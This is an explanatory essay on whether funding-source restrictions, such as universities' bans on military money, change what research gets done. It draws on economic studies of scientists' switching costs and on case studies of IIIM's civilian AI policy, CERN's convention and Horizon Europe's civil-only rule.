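# Do funding-source restrictions change what research programs produce?

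## What a funding restriction is and what it could change

Some laboratories, universities and research programmes refuse money from certain funders, most often the military and sometimes industries such as tobacco. A university may not want its staff to help build weapons, or a laboratory may fear that a sponsor will influence what it studies. Organisations that work on AI safety face a similar choice when an AI company or a government offers to fund their research.

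A funding restriction may change who pays for research, or where it happens, without changing the research itself. Many German universities, for example, have adopted civil clauses, which are written commitments to do only civilian or peaceful research. A researcher who cannot take defence money at one university may do the same work on a civilian grant, or the defence ministry may pay for it at another university nearby. Both critics and supporters of civil clauses usually assume that the clauses keep some research away from the armed forces. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the chief technology officer of Rheinmetall, Germany's biggest defence contractor, called the civil clause "a relic of the past", while *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) collects arguments for keeping it.

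### The missing comparison

To settle the matter one would need two histories of the same university, one with the ban and one without it. Nobody ever has both. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" and gave it a simple notation. Let u be the thing under study, here a university. Let Y(u, t) be the outcome if the university adopts a ban, for instance the number of radar papers that its staff publish over the next ten years, and let Y(u, c) be the outcome if it does not. The effect of the ban on that university is

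Y(u, t) − Y(u, c).

The university either adopts the ban or does not, so an observer sees one of the two terms and has to infer the other.

Holland described two ways round the problem. The first, which he called the scientific solution, is to measure the university before and after the ban and assume that the earlier figure would have held without it. That assumption is often reasonable for a stable piece of laboratory equipment, but much harder to believe of a university over ten years, in which defence budgets rise and fall, professors retire and fields go out of fashion. The second, the statistical solution, estimates an average effect, E[Y(u, t)] − E[Y(u, c)], by comparing universities that have bans with universities that do not. This works only if the two groups would have behaved alike without any ban, which is doubtful because universities choose their own bans. A university with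 hardly any defence work gives up very little by adopting one, so a survey could find few military projects at universities with bans even if no ban had ever stopped a project.

Historians face the same difficulty. Wang's *The politics of big science in the Cold War* (1995) described how Paul Forman and Daniel Kevles reached radically different views of American physics in the 1940s and 1950s, when the armed forces were among its main patrons. Forman argued that physicists enjoyed only "the illusion of autonomy" under military sponsorship, while Kevles argued that the tie to national security had diversified the field and that most physicists welcomed it. More archival work on what physicists did may not settle the dispute, because it depends partly on what American physics would have become under a different patron.

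### Rules about who pays and rules about what the money buys

A source restriction is a research body's rule against accepting money from a particular kind of funder. For example, a university senate might forbid its departments to sign contracts with the defence ministry. Civil clauses are similar, but many of them restrict the purpose of the research rather than who funds it.

A use restriction is a funder's rule about what its own money may pay for. For example, Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027, funds only research "with an exclusive focus on civil applications", as SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes. According to the European Commission's *White Paper on options for enhancing support for research and development* (2024), the Commission had proposed a non-exclusive focus on civil applications, but the European Parliament and the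 Council made it exclusive. The American rule of 2001 that limited federal money for human embryonic stem-cell research to cell lines that already existed was also a use restriction.

Changes in government use restrictions are useful to study because they have a date and reach a whole field at once, but the evidence may not apply to source restrictions, which put researchers in a different position. A funder with a use restriction still has its budget to spend, so scientists have a reason to move towards the topics it supports. A funder that a university has refused can take the same project and money to another institution. A use restriction also applies to everyone who seeks that funder's money, whereas a source restriction covers only the staff of one institution, who can leave. People may also be less eager to get round a rule they helped to write than one a government imposed, and Altmann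 and colleagues' collection describes most German civil clauses as the product of long discussion among researchers, students and administrative staff.

Under both kinds of restriction, a particular project loses a particular funder. Evidence about use restrictions is therefore a fairly good guide to how easily scientists find another funder, but a much weaker guide to whether the work moves to another institution.

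### Five things that can happen to a project

In a hypothetical case, a group of electrical engineers at a university studies how to detect weak radar echoes among stronger reflections from waves and rain. The defence ministry pays for the group's equipment and two doctoral students. The university then bans military funding.

The group may drop radar. A health research council has money for ultrasound imaging, which uses similar mathematics, so the students begin to work on heart scans. This is redirection, in which the restriction changes the research programme's topics.

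Or the engineers may go to the national weather service, which also wants to read faint echoes through rain, and the weather service pays for the same study. In this case, which we can call replacement, the same work continues under another funder. Scientists sometimes have several possible funders for one project. Wang relates that in April 1957 Stanford physicists sent a single proposal, for a two-mile electron accelerator, to the Atomic Energy Commission, the Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation. If Stanford had refused defence money, two of the three agencies would have remained, and the Atomic Energy Commission later offered to fund the machine alone. The Commission also made nuclear weapons, however, so it might not have counted as a civilian funder. The case also shows a limit to replacement, since the National Science Foundation and the Navy's research office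 could hardly have afforded the accelerator by themselves.

Relocation moves the same work to another organisation. The ministry gives the radar contract to a company or a second university, and the lead engineer may go with it. A university can cause relocation on a large scale through divestment, which means separating itself from a laboratory it owned or ran. If the radar group belonged to such a laboratory, the engineers might keep their desks, contracts and sponsor, and change only their employer.

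With relabelling, the same work continues under a description that satisfies the rule, and even the employer stays the same. Suppose the ban exempts basic research. The engineers retitle their study of low-flying aircraft as a study of the statistics of weak signals in noise, the university's committee approves it, and the ministry keeps paying.

The last possibility is loss, in which the work stops and nothing takes its place. No other funder is interested, the students leave, the equipment goes into storage, and nobody elsewhere takes up the question.

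| Outcome | The university's own list of projects | Radar research everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Redirection | Radar disappears, ultrasound appears | Falls, unless others take up the work |
| Replacement | Radar stays, with a new payer | Unchanged |
| Relocation | Radar disappears | Unchanged |
| Relabelling | Radar stays, under a new title | Unchanged |
| Loss | Radar disappears | Falls |

Real cases can mix these outcomes. The engineers may turn to ultrasound while the ministry hires a company to finish the radar study. The university's research has then changed, but the total amount of radar research has not. This relocation is a success if the university wanted only to stay out of military work, but a failure if it wanted less of that work done anywhere.

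Relocation also distorts comparisons between universities. Suppose two universities have ten radar projects each. One adopts a ban, and all ten of its projects move to the other, which now has twenty. Someone who uses the second university to estimate how many projects the first would have had without the ban will conclude that the first lost twenty. It actually lost ten, and the two universities together lost none.

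Relabelling is hard to detect for a different reason. Studies usually rely on project lists and abstracts, which are the texts researchers have rewritten. One remedy is to compare project descriptions with the resulting publications, as *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) does for European and American health programmes. If the descriptions change but the publications don't, relabelling is a likely explanation. Counting words alone is not enough. *Science under Threat* (2026), a natural experiment in economics, includes an analysis that sorts papers on gender, race and the environment by a list of politically flagged words. This method can show a change in the use of those words, but not whether economists gave up the topics or kept studying them in other terms.

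### Selection and steering

A ban can only undo an influence that the funder's money had. That influence can be selection or steering, which are easy to confuse because both leave a funder with projects that match its interests. In selection, the funder picks projects that researchers already wanted to do. This would be the case if the lead engineer had wanted to study faint echoes since her doctorate and the ministry chose her proposal from among many. In steering, the money leads researchers to projects they would not otherwise have chosen, for example if she was working on ultrasound and moved to radar because the ministry had money for it.

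Tobacco industry grants to scientists show how selection and steering can occur together. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares academic funding by tobacco companies with that by large technology companies, describes selection by tobacco firms, which sought out research that might shift the blame for disease from smoking to other causes. It adds that researchers who needed grants would probably have adjusted their questions to improve their chances. That would be steering, but it is inferred from incentives, not observed. Some funders may prefer selection because they think it works better. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) cites the view that the most effective way to promote a topic is to give resources to people who already work on it.

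A ban changes research topics only where the funder was steering or where nobody replaces the lost money. If there was only selection and the weather service makes up all the lost money, the engineer keeps studying radar, because she still wants to and can still afford to. If the ministry had steered her towards radar and the new money comes with no conditions, she returns to ultrasound. If there was only selection but nobody replaces the money, she must do less or do what someone else will pay for, so her research changes even though the ministry never altered her preferences. The new funder may steer as well. If she moves to ultrasound because a health council offers grants for it, she is following the council's priorities instead of the ministry's.

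Studies need careful design to tell steering from selection. In *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026) followed the publications of scientists who won American energy grants and of similar scientists who served as controls, using text analysis to measure how close each group's papers came to the grant's topic. It points to selection if the winners' papers were already closer before the grant, and to steering if they move closer afterwards. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) offers researchers a hypothetical grant of random size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and random length, from two to ten years. It asks them to choose the two most important changes the grant would allow from a list of five, one of which is to pursue projects less related to their current work. Because the terms are random, differences between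 the answers for large and small grants cannot come from who sought which grant, but the answers record only what researchers expect to do.

### Basic research and dual-use research

Many restrictions depend on one of two terms, both hard to define. The first is basic research, which is done to understand something, with no particular application in view. The *Frascati Manual* (2015), the OECD's guide to measuring research and development, defines it in nearly the same words and contrasts it with applied research. The definition depends on the work's aim, not its sponsor, so the military can fund basic research. The Office of Naval Research sponsored Stanford's early linear accelerators, and Robert Hofstadter used one of them for electron-scattering experiments in the years before his Nobel prize in physics. A ban on military funding that exempted basic research would have allowed those experiments,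 while a ban on all military funding would have stopped them or moved them to another sponsor.

A sponsor may have an application in mind when the researcher has none. A mathematician may prove a theorem about weak signals in noise out of curiosity, while the ministry that funds her sees it as a step towards better air defence. If a rule doesn't specify whose aim counts, research can be relabelled to fit it. The same difficulty arises outside universities' own rules. EU export controls exempt basic scientific research, but SIPRI finds that the exemption lacks clarity and consistency in practice.

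Dual-use research has both civilian and military applications. The radar study is a clear example, since the same method detects rain and aircraft. In its white paper, the European Commission conceded that research funding has no common definition of "dual use". The European Investment Bank, for instance, requires that most of the expected revenue come from civilian applications. The Commission also observed that in fundamental research people do not always know at the start where the results will be used. The European Commission's *What are dual-use technologies?* lists artificial intelligence, advanced materials, biotechnologies, satellites and drones, among others. A ban on military research could cover much of an engineering faculty's work if read strictly, but might cover only weapons design if read leniently.

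### What each kind of evidence can show

Different kinds of evidence capture different outcomes. Economic theory can identify the conditions under which a refused grant would change a scientist's topic, but not how often those conditions hold. Written clauses show what an institution forbids, and audits of its projects show whether it approved work that seems to breach the rule, but neither reveals the projects that nobody proposed. Counts of applications to a military fund can show researchers staying away from it, but not what they did instead. Historical cases are the best evidence of relocation because they can follow people and contracts from one organisation to another, though none can show what would have happened otherwise. Paired descriptions, in which researchers present one project to two audiences, can expose relabelling. To measure the effects of grants, Azoulay and Li (2022),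 in *Scientific Grant Funding*, recommended randomised trials and methods that approximate them. Universities are unlikely to be assigned bans at random, so the nearest substitute is a natural experiment, in which a real event changes funding for some researchers and not others, and the two groups can be compared. Such events usually begin with a funder's decision rather than a university's refusal, so they are indirect evidence about source restrictions. Comparisons of research by funder are easier and cover far more projects, but a difference between military and civilian portfolios could come from selection, steering or both.

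## What economic theory predicts when a funder is refused

Economists call money fungible when funding from one source can free up funding from another. Suppose a laboratory would spend $200,000 of its own money on a radar study with or without outside funding. The defence ministry then offers $200,000 for radar. The laboratory accepts and spends its own $200,000 on the next project on its list, which is ultrasound. The accounts show a military radar study, but the grant's effect was to add the ultrasound work. If the laboratory later refuses the ministry's money, it will pay for radar itself and drop ultrasound, so a ban can end a project that the refused funder never paid for.

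A ban does not change a laboratory's research if the laboratory can replace the money on equal terms and the refused funder was choosing work that already suited it rather than influencing the work. But most grants pay for one named project, so a laboratory with little money of its own cannot move funds from elsewhere and must find another funder who wants the same study. Natural experiments are needed to estimate how much private money replaces lost federal grants, but theory can predict what follows from each possible answer.

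### A laboratory with ten projects

A hypothetical laboratory has ten projects, four of them on defence grants. Three of the four are on topics the researchers wanted to study anyway, and one exists because the defence ministry asked for it. The laboratory gives up all four grants. This example assumes for now that any civilian money the laboratory finds is new to the field, and that the ministry spends the refused money only if a contractor takes over a project.

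In case A, civilian funders replace all four grants and attach no conditions. The three projects that researchers chose themselves continue, and the researcher on the fourth goes back to a topic she prefers. The laboratory still has ten projects and the field has as many as before, but each has one fewer on the ministry's topic.

In case B, civilian money replaces the funding for two of the three projects the laboratory chose itself. The third ends, and so does the one the ministry asked for. The laboratory is left with eight projects, and the field loses two, one of which nobody had steered.

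Case C begins like case B, but a contractor takes up the two projects that the laboratory dropped. The laboratory again has eight projects, and the field has lost none.

| Case | Laboratory's projects | Laboratory's defence grants | Change in the whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, one on a new topic | 4 → 0 | One project changes topic |
| B | 8 | 4 → 0 | Two projects fewer |
| C | 8 | 4 → 0 | None |

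Defence funding falls from 40% of the laboratory's projects to zero in all three cases, so a university that reported only this figure would report the same success in each. A full list of the laboratory's projects would not distinguish B from C either, because loss and relocation look the same on such a list.

The prediction also assumes that the ministry leaves the refused money unspent and that the civilian money is new. A ministry seldom leaves its budget unspent. If in case A it gives four new grants to other laboratories, the field has four more projects than before the ban, and the ministry funds as many as it did then. That gain disappears if the civilian money was not new. A research council with a fixed budget that picks up the laboratory's four projects must turn down four others, whose applicants may then go to the ministry. If the ministry funds them, the two funders have swapped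 projects and the total is the same as before the ban.

Case A also assumes that the steered researcher changes topic as soon as her funding allows it. Whether she would depends on the cost of changing.

### The price of moving a scientist

The switching cost is the extra money needed to get a scientist to move to a different topic. University scientists largely choose their own work, as the economist Kyle Myers (2016) observed in *The Direction of Biomedical Science*, so anyone who wants to influence it has to change their incentives and wait for them to respond. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's funder of medical research, does this in a way that reveals the switching cost. By default, its applicants propose almost whatever they like. The NIH also publishes requests for applications, which set money aside for a stated topic, and a scientist who answers one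 may have to shift her work towards that topic.

In *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), these targeted calls serve as a test of how far scientists will move for money. Myers first needed a measure of distance between topics, and took it from an algorithm that compares the text of a call with the scientist's earlier publications. Each term j in a document x gets a weight,

w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1/f(j)),

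where f(j) is how often the term occurs in the whole literature and λ(j, x) depends on how often it occurs in that document. The similarity of two documents is the sum, over all terms, of the weight in one multiplied by the weight in the other. Two texts that both keep mentioning a rare virus score high, while two that share only common words score low.

Distance is measured in standard deviations of these scores, and one standard deviation is a smaller step than it may sound. In the online appendix, Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A closer-than-average next project would be a dengue vaccine trial in the same species. An average one would be a vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus, also in rhesus monkeys, and a further-than-average one would be a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses. Each step along this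 list is roughly one standard deviation.

Myers then estimated who applies to which call. A larger pot of money attracts more rivals, and the prospect of rivals discourages applicants, so a simple comparison understates scientists' interest in money. Myers therefore predicted each scientist's chance of applying from the size of the pot and the similarity of the topic, added up everyone else's chances to get the number of rivals that scientist should expect, and estimated the decision again with that number included. The data cover about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and the average chance of an application was about 5.5 in 10,000. In one version of the estimate, a pot larger by one standard deviation raises that chance by 2.4 in 10,000 if rivals are left out and by 4.1 in 10,000 if they are included. A topic closer by one standard deviation raises it by 17.5 in 10,000.

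Measured in standard deviations, a scientist's similarity to the topic has about four times the effect of money. The effect of similarity is concentrated among scientists already very near the topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

The cost that people usually quote comes from the 2018 working paper. According to its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, which implies a starting grant of about $330,000 a year. The published abstract of 2020 has no dollar figure and says only that a small change of direction takes "a substantial amount of funding in expectation", but the fourfold increase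 is still in the paper's appendix. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), give the result as an elasticity of about 0.1, which means that 10% more expected funding changes similarity by about 1%.

The two versions also differ on whether targeted funding is worth the extra cost. In 2018 Myers judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research "quite similar". In 2020 he viewed targeted grants more favourably, because more productive scientists pursue them and their output may more than offset the extra cost.

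The fourfold figure may be an upper-end estimate for other fields. Biomedical laboratories are expensive to convert because single pieces of equipment routinely cost over $100,000, while mathematicians don't need such equipment. NIH staff also told Myers that they use targeted calls to fund areas where the institutes had no active grants. If scientists were avoiding those areas for some reason other than distance, the estimate treats their dislike of the topic as part of the difficulty of moving to it. Requests from Congress may bias the estimate downward, because they tend to follow disease burden and scientific opportunity, which scientists also care about.

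### What a high switching cost implies

If moving scientists to new topics is this expensive, a funder with grants of ordinary size will mostly attract people who already work close to its topic. Three self-chosen projects out of four is then a plausible ratio for the laboratory above. People who fear that military or industrial money redirects whole departments probably overestimate how much one grant can change what one person studies.

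The same cost works against the people who want a ban to turn research towards civilian ends. Let V be the value to a scientist of a grant on her present topic, W the value of a grant on another topic, and c her switching cost. She moves if

W − c > V.

A ban lowers V, the value to a researcher of continuing her current work. On the 2018 figures, V is about $330,000 a year and c, the cost of switching topics, is about $1 million, so before the ban she would need an offer of more than $1.33 million to switch. If the ban takes V to zero, she still needs $1 million, which is three times an ordinary grant. She would do better to look for another funder for her current work or take it to another employer. High switching costs therefore make redirection less likely and the other outcomes more likely, including loss of the work if nobody else will fund it.

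This arithmetic overstates the scientist's bargaining position. The NIH applicants in Myers's data could always ignore a targeted call and apply in the open competition. A researcher whose only funder has gone may lose her students and perhaps her post, which would put V well below zero, and she might then change topic for an ordinary grant. The grant would not compensate her for the setback of switching, which would show in her work. *The pivot penalty in research* (2025) reports that the impact of new work falls steeply the further researchers move from what they did before, and that the penalty remains substantial when outside shocks push them out of an area. Some researchers will find the move easier than others. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) links a varied set of collaborators with greater change in a scientist's interests, and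 a large network with more stability.

Switching costs also apply to returning to an old topic. The researcher whom the ministry steered to a new topic has since bought equipment for it, trained students in it and published on it, so when the ministry's money ends, her old topic is far from her current work. She may well stay on the new one, in which case even the single change of topic in case A does not happen. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein 2019) summarised the working paper as finding that many researchers went back to their primary interests when the award ended. Myers reported in slides from 2024 that the redirections do persist, and this deserves more weight as the author's own later account. A ban imposed before a funder has moved anyone should therefore preserve more of the original research agenda than one imposed after twenty years of grants.

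### Freedom as part of the pay

Equipment and training explain only part of the switching cost. Scientists also care what they work on, and economists have tried to estimate how much money that preference is worth to them.

Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compared job offers to biologists. In the model, as Myers sets it out, a scientist of ability γ receives the wage

w = γ + γ(φβ − α)S,

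where S is 1 if the job lets her take part in science, for instance by publishing, and 0 if it doesn't. The term α is her taste for science, β is what the firm earns from letting her do it, and φ is her share of the gains. A science-oriented job pays less whenever α is greater than φβ. A plain comparison of salaries would hide this, because abler scientists get both the better pay and the more scientific jobs. Stern therefore compared several offers to the same person, and found that the firms which gave more room for science offered less money. The study is about taking part in science more than about free choice of topic, so it supports the idea that scientists will pay for autonomy without giving the price of a particular subject.

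Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein modeled the choice of topic directly in *Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation* (2008). In a simplified version, R is the wage a scientist accepts if she may choose her project, z is the extra pay she wants for working on one she would not have chosen, and q is the chance that she would have chosen the project her employer wants. A university pays R and gets the desired project with probability q. A firm that assigns projects pays R + (1 − q)z and always gets it. If q is three quarters, as in the laboratory above, the firm pays a quarter of z more than the university. The economists concluded that early research, whose payoff is distant and uncertain, belongs in universities, where scientists cost less, and that firms should take over closer to a product, when control over the project is worth the higher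 wage.

This suggests that a refused funder can most easily relocate work that is close to an application. The contractor in case C will readily take on a radar system that is nearly ready to build. It has much less reason to pay a premium for an open-ended study of weak signals, so that study is more likely to end if no civilian funder steps in. The ban also takes away some of the freedom of an engineer who accepted a university salary in return for choosing her own topics, if only the ministry will fund the topic she prefers. The contractor may then not need to offer her much to leave.

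### Who enters and who stays

Myers's estimates describe people who already have a publication record, because the measure of distance depends on one. A doctoral student has published little or nothing and has hardly any switching cost. If funding determines which students a field takes on and which can stay, a funder can change a field over twenty years without persuading any established scientist to change topic.

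*Below the Surface* (2026) reports that, across all disciplines taken together, funding drives the number of researchers, largely through salaries, although in some fields, including biomedicine, headcount has grown much faster than funding. The Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* notes that grants often pay for students and postdoctoral researchers, and that gaps in funding affect whom a laboratory hires. Turnover is also fast. The Scientist's *Scientists Don't Stay for Long in Their Jobs Anymore* describes a study of more than 100,000 researchers in astronomy, robotics and ecology. About half of recent entrants had left their discipline after five years, whereas it took 35 years for half of those who entered in the 1960s to leave. If people left at a steady rate, only about a quarter of a recent cohort would remain after ten years.

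Targeted grants may not be the main way new researchers enter a field. In Myers's data, new investigators made up about 20% of applicants to targeted calls and 26% in the open competition. But these applicants already lead projects, and the figures don't include the students whom grant-holders hire.

The objection therefore limits the reassuring half of the argument to the short run. A funder that moves few established scientists may still influence what the next generation studies, especially if it provides a large share of a field's money. The effect of a ban depends largely on how many institutions adopt it. If one laboratory refuses the ministry's money, a student who wants to work on radar can apply to another university, where the ministry may now have four more grants to offer. If every university in a country refused the ministry and no civilian funder took its place, fewer people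 would train in radar. Within ten or fifteen years, that could change the field far more than any shift in what existing staff worked on when the ban began.

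## Institutes and programmes that exclude military money in writing

A ban's effect depends on its wording, who applies it, and whether anyone at the institution wanted to do what it forbids. Three written rules differ on all these points. An AI laboratory in Iceland refuses military money, the physics laboratory CERN refuses military work, and the European Union's research programme funds only projects with civilian aims.

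### An AI laboratory's policy

The Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM) is a non-profit laboratory in Reykjavik, founded in 2009 to bring academic research into industry. In August 2015 it announced a policy against military work and reported that every employee and board member supported it (IIIM, 2015). Its managing director, Kristinn Thórisson, thought the policy fitting for a country without a standing army.

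Most of the policy concerns purposes. IIIM promises to avoid any project intended to injure people, invade their privacy, break the law, or commit or prepare an act of war. Under clause 2.2, it also "will not accept military funding for its activities", but the clause defines military funding by its purpose rather than its source, as money "explicitly intended for furthering a military agenda" or for preparing or committing an act of war. Suppose a navy's research office offers a grant to study how software should plan when it runs short of memory, and attaches no military task. The clause could be read to forbid the grant because a navy's agenda is military by nature, or to allow it because nobody has stated a military aim.

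Clause 2.3 bars IIIM from collaborating with any organisation controlled by military authorities or explicitly sponsored "in part or in whole" by military funding. The clause's 5-15 rule also excludes civilian institutions with a history of military projects if military funds sponsored 15% or more of their projects over the past five years.

This rule measures defence work by its share of projects, not its share of income. A hypothetical institute with 100 projects passes at 10% if ten of them are large defence contracts that bring in 60% of its income. If it instead has twenty tiny defence projects that bring in 2% of its income, it fails at 20%. The result also depends on what counts as the institution. A computer science department with 60 defence projects out of 100 is far over the limit, but if its university has 2,000 projects and no other defence work, the university is at only 3%.

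IIIM's public description of the rule was stricter than the rule itself. In its press release, IIIM announced a stance against any organisation "even partially funded by military in the last five years", and Robohub's *Icelandic research institute unveils ethical robotics policy* (2015) repeated this with slight changes. The actual clause still allows IIIM to partner with a university that has 14% military projects.

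IIIM's published policy does not establish a committee, a reporting duty or a penalty. Thórisson wrote in the newsletter that launched it (IIIM, 2015) that the details of execution "remain to be fleshed out". A small laboratory may not need much procedure, since a director who signs every contract can apply the rule personally. But outsiders have no record of decisions to check and cannot tell how IIIM interprets its own definition.

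IIIM updated the policy on 6 April 2025. Between the *Ethics Policy* of 2015 and *A Civilian A.I. Policy*, the board rewrote its reasons but did not change the rules.

| Part of the policy | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses 1 to 2.3 | Original wording | Same wording |
| Military share of AI research | A large portion of the most advanced research | A significant portion of basic research, after a great increase in civilian applied research |
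| Surveillance | Edward Snowden and the US National Security Agency | Unnamed "brave individuals" and governments in general |
| Examples of AI | Siri, Google's search engine, IBM's Watson | ChatGPT, AlphaFold, humanoid robots |
| Claim to novelty | No other laboratory known to have such a policy | First of its kind in 2015 and possibly still unique |

The 2025 introduction also warns that AI may benefit only "a handful of countries or companies". The mention of companies is new, but IIIM added no clause on corporate money. The policy still targets military funders, which seemed the most threatening in 2015.

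The press release presented the policy as the first to reject technology for military operations, but CERN's convention is more than sixty years older. The newsletter's narrower claim, that IIIM was the first AI laboratory with such a policy, is more plausible. It also suggests that few others followed. IIIM had hoped to prompt other researchers to act, and Thórisson told Iceland Review (2015) that people who had already thought about the issue responded very warmly, while the rest of the field gave little feedback in the first weeks.

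### A licence that restricts users

A laboratory that refuses military money may still publish software that an army can download. Thórisson and Brent Britton wrote the CADIA clause, named after the Center for Analysis and Design of Intelligent Agents at Reykjavik University, to deal with this. Anyone can add the clause to a software licence to forbid military or unethical uses of the software. The clause relies on copyright. Copying a program requires the owner's permission, which the licence gives on the condition that users obey the clause, so a user who breaks that condition is copying without permission.

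The clause thus restricts users of the research, whoever funded it. Its reach is limited because copyright protects the code and not the method, so an arms company that reads the accompanying paper can write its own program. The owner also cannot enforce the clause without finding out about a violation, which is unlikely if the user works in secret.

Jaeger and Geiger, researchers in Tübingen, later designed stricter terms in *Civil Software Licenses*. These bar the use of their software in building any weapon or by any body with legal authority to employ weapons, and require anyone who adapts the software to pass on the same terms. The wording would probably exclude most police forces, whereas IIIM's policy let it develop software for Icelandic patrol officers. According to the Civil Software Licenses site, the standard definition of open source does not allow a licence to exclude a field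 of use, so this software probably doesn't qualify. If so, a project that accepts only open-source components could not use it.

### Who paid for the Icelandic research

IIIM's best-known line of AI research began several years before the policy. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) described AERA, a design for machines that keep learning after they leave the laboratory. After about 20 hours of watching people interview each other about recycling, the test system took either role in such an interview without a mistake. The group's long-term aim was to control machinery such as robots, cars and power grids. An army could also use a controller that copes with unfamiliar conditions, so the research is dual-use in principle.

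Civilian public funders paid for the work. Nivel and colleagues thanked RANNIS, the Icelandic research funder, and HUMANOBS, a European project that planned to build a virtual television host that could interview people, according to the EU database CORDIS. HUMANOBS ran from January 2009 to June 2012 and cost about €3.1 million, of which the EU contributed about €2.0 million, according to the copy of the EU's data in *HUMANOBS*. IIIM itself received 400 million Icelandic krónur (about $3.1 million) from the Icelandic Centre for Research, Iceland Review reported, and worked with companies such as Össur, which makes prosthetic limbs.

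Similar work elsewhere did have defence money. Nivel and colleagues compared AERA with Soar, an older architecture that also aims at a complete thinking system and that a University of Michigan group helped develop. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011), a paper on Soar, acknowledges two contracts involving DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and US Navy organisations, and a university fellowship. Developers also used such architectures in military simulations, according to *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023).

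Military sponsors were therefore willing to pay for research of this general kind, and a European group could do it without them. The two designs differ, for example in how they handle time and limited computing power, but the two groups also had different theories of intelligence, and comparing only two cases can't show whether the theories or the sponsors caused the differences. There is also no sign that the policy made IIIM give anything up. Robohub credited the institute with rejecting the billions of dollars spent on military contracts, but IIIM didn't announce that it had turned down any offer. The rule it wrote in 2015 would have allowed all of its known funders in 2013.

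### CERN's convention

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has had a rule against military work since its founding. Twelve European states signed its convention in 1953, and the convention came into force the following year. Under it, the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. John Ellis, a theoretical physicist who wrote the chapter on CERN in Altmann and colleagues' collection, finds the French text clearer. It commits CERN to refrain from any activity for military purposes.

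CERN's duty to publish its results supports the ban. A sponsor who wants secret results cannot place a contract there, even under a harmless title, so relabelling military work is harder than at a university whose rule covers only the stated aim. Armed forces can still read the published results.

CERN applies the rule mainly through its partners, because some 12,000 outside researchers from more than 100 countries do most of the experimental work. Member states accept the convention when they join. Other countries sign cooperation agreements to use the results only for non-military purposes, and the memoranda for individual experiments contain similar terms. Visiting researchers count as CERN personnel and must follow its code of conduct. Ellis concedes that CERN can hardly monitor whether they all do.

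CERN's clause does turn institutions away. Ellis recalls a visit to a possible partner where talks collapsed after the hosts revealed that they worked on military lasers. In another case, CERN checked an institute that had asked to collaborate, learned that it worked on ballistic missiles, and ended the discussion. These are the clearest examples among the three rules of a clause stopping something that people wanted to do. Both institutes presumably continued their military work, but nobody can follow up what became of the proposed projects because Ellis, who supports the clause, withholds the names of the institutes and countries.

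CERN makes an exception for some establishments that do military research, provided that a fence across the campus separates the military groups from the civilian ones. Only the civilian groups may join its projects. Unlike IIIM's 5-15 rule, this condition depends only on whether the military work is kept separate, not on how much of it the partner does. A partner can meet it by moving some of its staff across the site, without dropping any military projects.

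Ellis argues that avoiding military work was essential to making CERN a worldwide centre. CERN has hosted teams from India and Pakistan, from Israel and Palestine, and from Iran and the United States. The effect is plausible, but it concerns who takes part more than what they study. It is hard to test. Ellis's other example of an open laboratory with worldwide participation, the accelerator centre DESY in Hamburg, also commits itself to peaceful research, so comparing the two cannot show whether that commitment matters.

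The clause probably had less effect on the total amount of military physics in Europe, because founding members that wanted nuclear weapons could build them at home. France's atomic energy commission, for instance, has a separate division for military applications. CERN's founders also included neutral Switzerland and Sweden and non-aligned Yugoslavia, which would have had little reason to join a weapons laboratory with members of NATO. Without the clause, CERN might have been smaller or never founded, rather than a laboratory that did military work.

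Recent disputes concern what the commitment to peaceful science requires when member states face a war. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN put collaborations on hold, and at the end of 2023 its council decided not to renew its agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes when they expired in 2024. It continued to work, under restrictions, with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, an international organisation on Russian territory. Altmann and colleagues object that the exclusions abandon the universality of science, and suggest that some of the excluded scientists may turn to military research, though they give no cases of this.

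A second dispute began at DESY in June 2024, when its directors asked whether the laboratory should still restrict itself to civilian research. Opponents started a petition. Ellis warned that DESY might need its own restriction to keep working with CERN. CERN's clause therefore gives partners a reason to keep their own restrictions. This influences research outside CERN, though how much it affected the DESY directors' thinking is unknown.

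### The European Union's civilian programme

The EU's rule, unlike the other two, is a use restriction. Applicants to Horizon Europe declare in the proposal that their project focuses exclusively on civil applications, and they assess its ethical and security risks themselves. Outside experts then judge its scientific quality, and the Commission arranges an ethics review of the proposals it intends to fund, with a closer examination of those that raise serious issues. The civil focus is a condition of the grant, and the Commission can check on recipients later.

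The test concerns the project's aim, not its technology. A consortium may propose a drone that navigates through smoke for fire brigades, even though an army could use its navigation method. A project proposing the same drone for battlefield reconnaissance would be ineligible. Because applicants write the statement of aims, reviewers depend heavily on what applicants choose to disclose. Evidence on how researchers describe the same project to civilian and military funders is directly relevant to this weakness.

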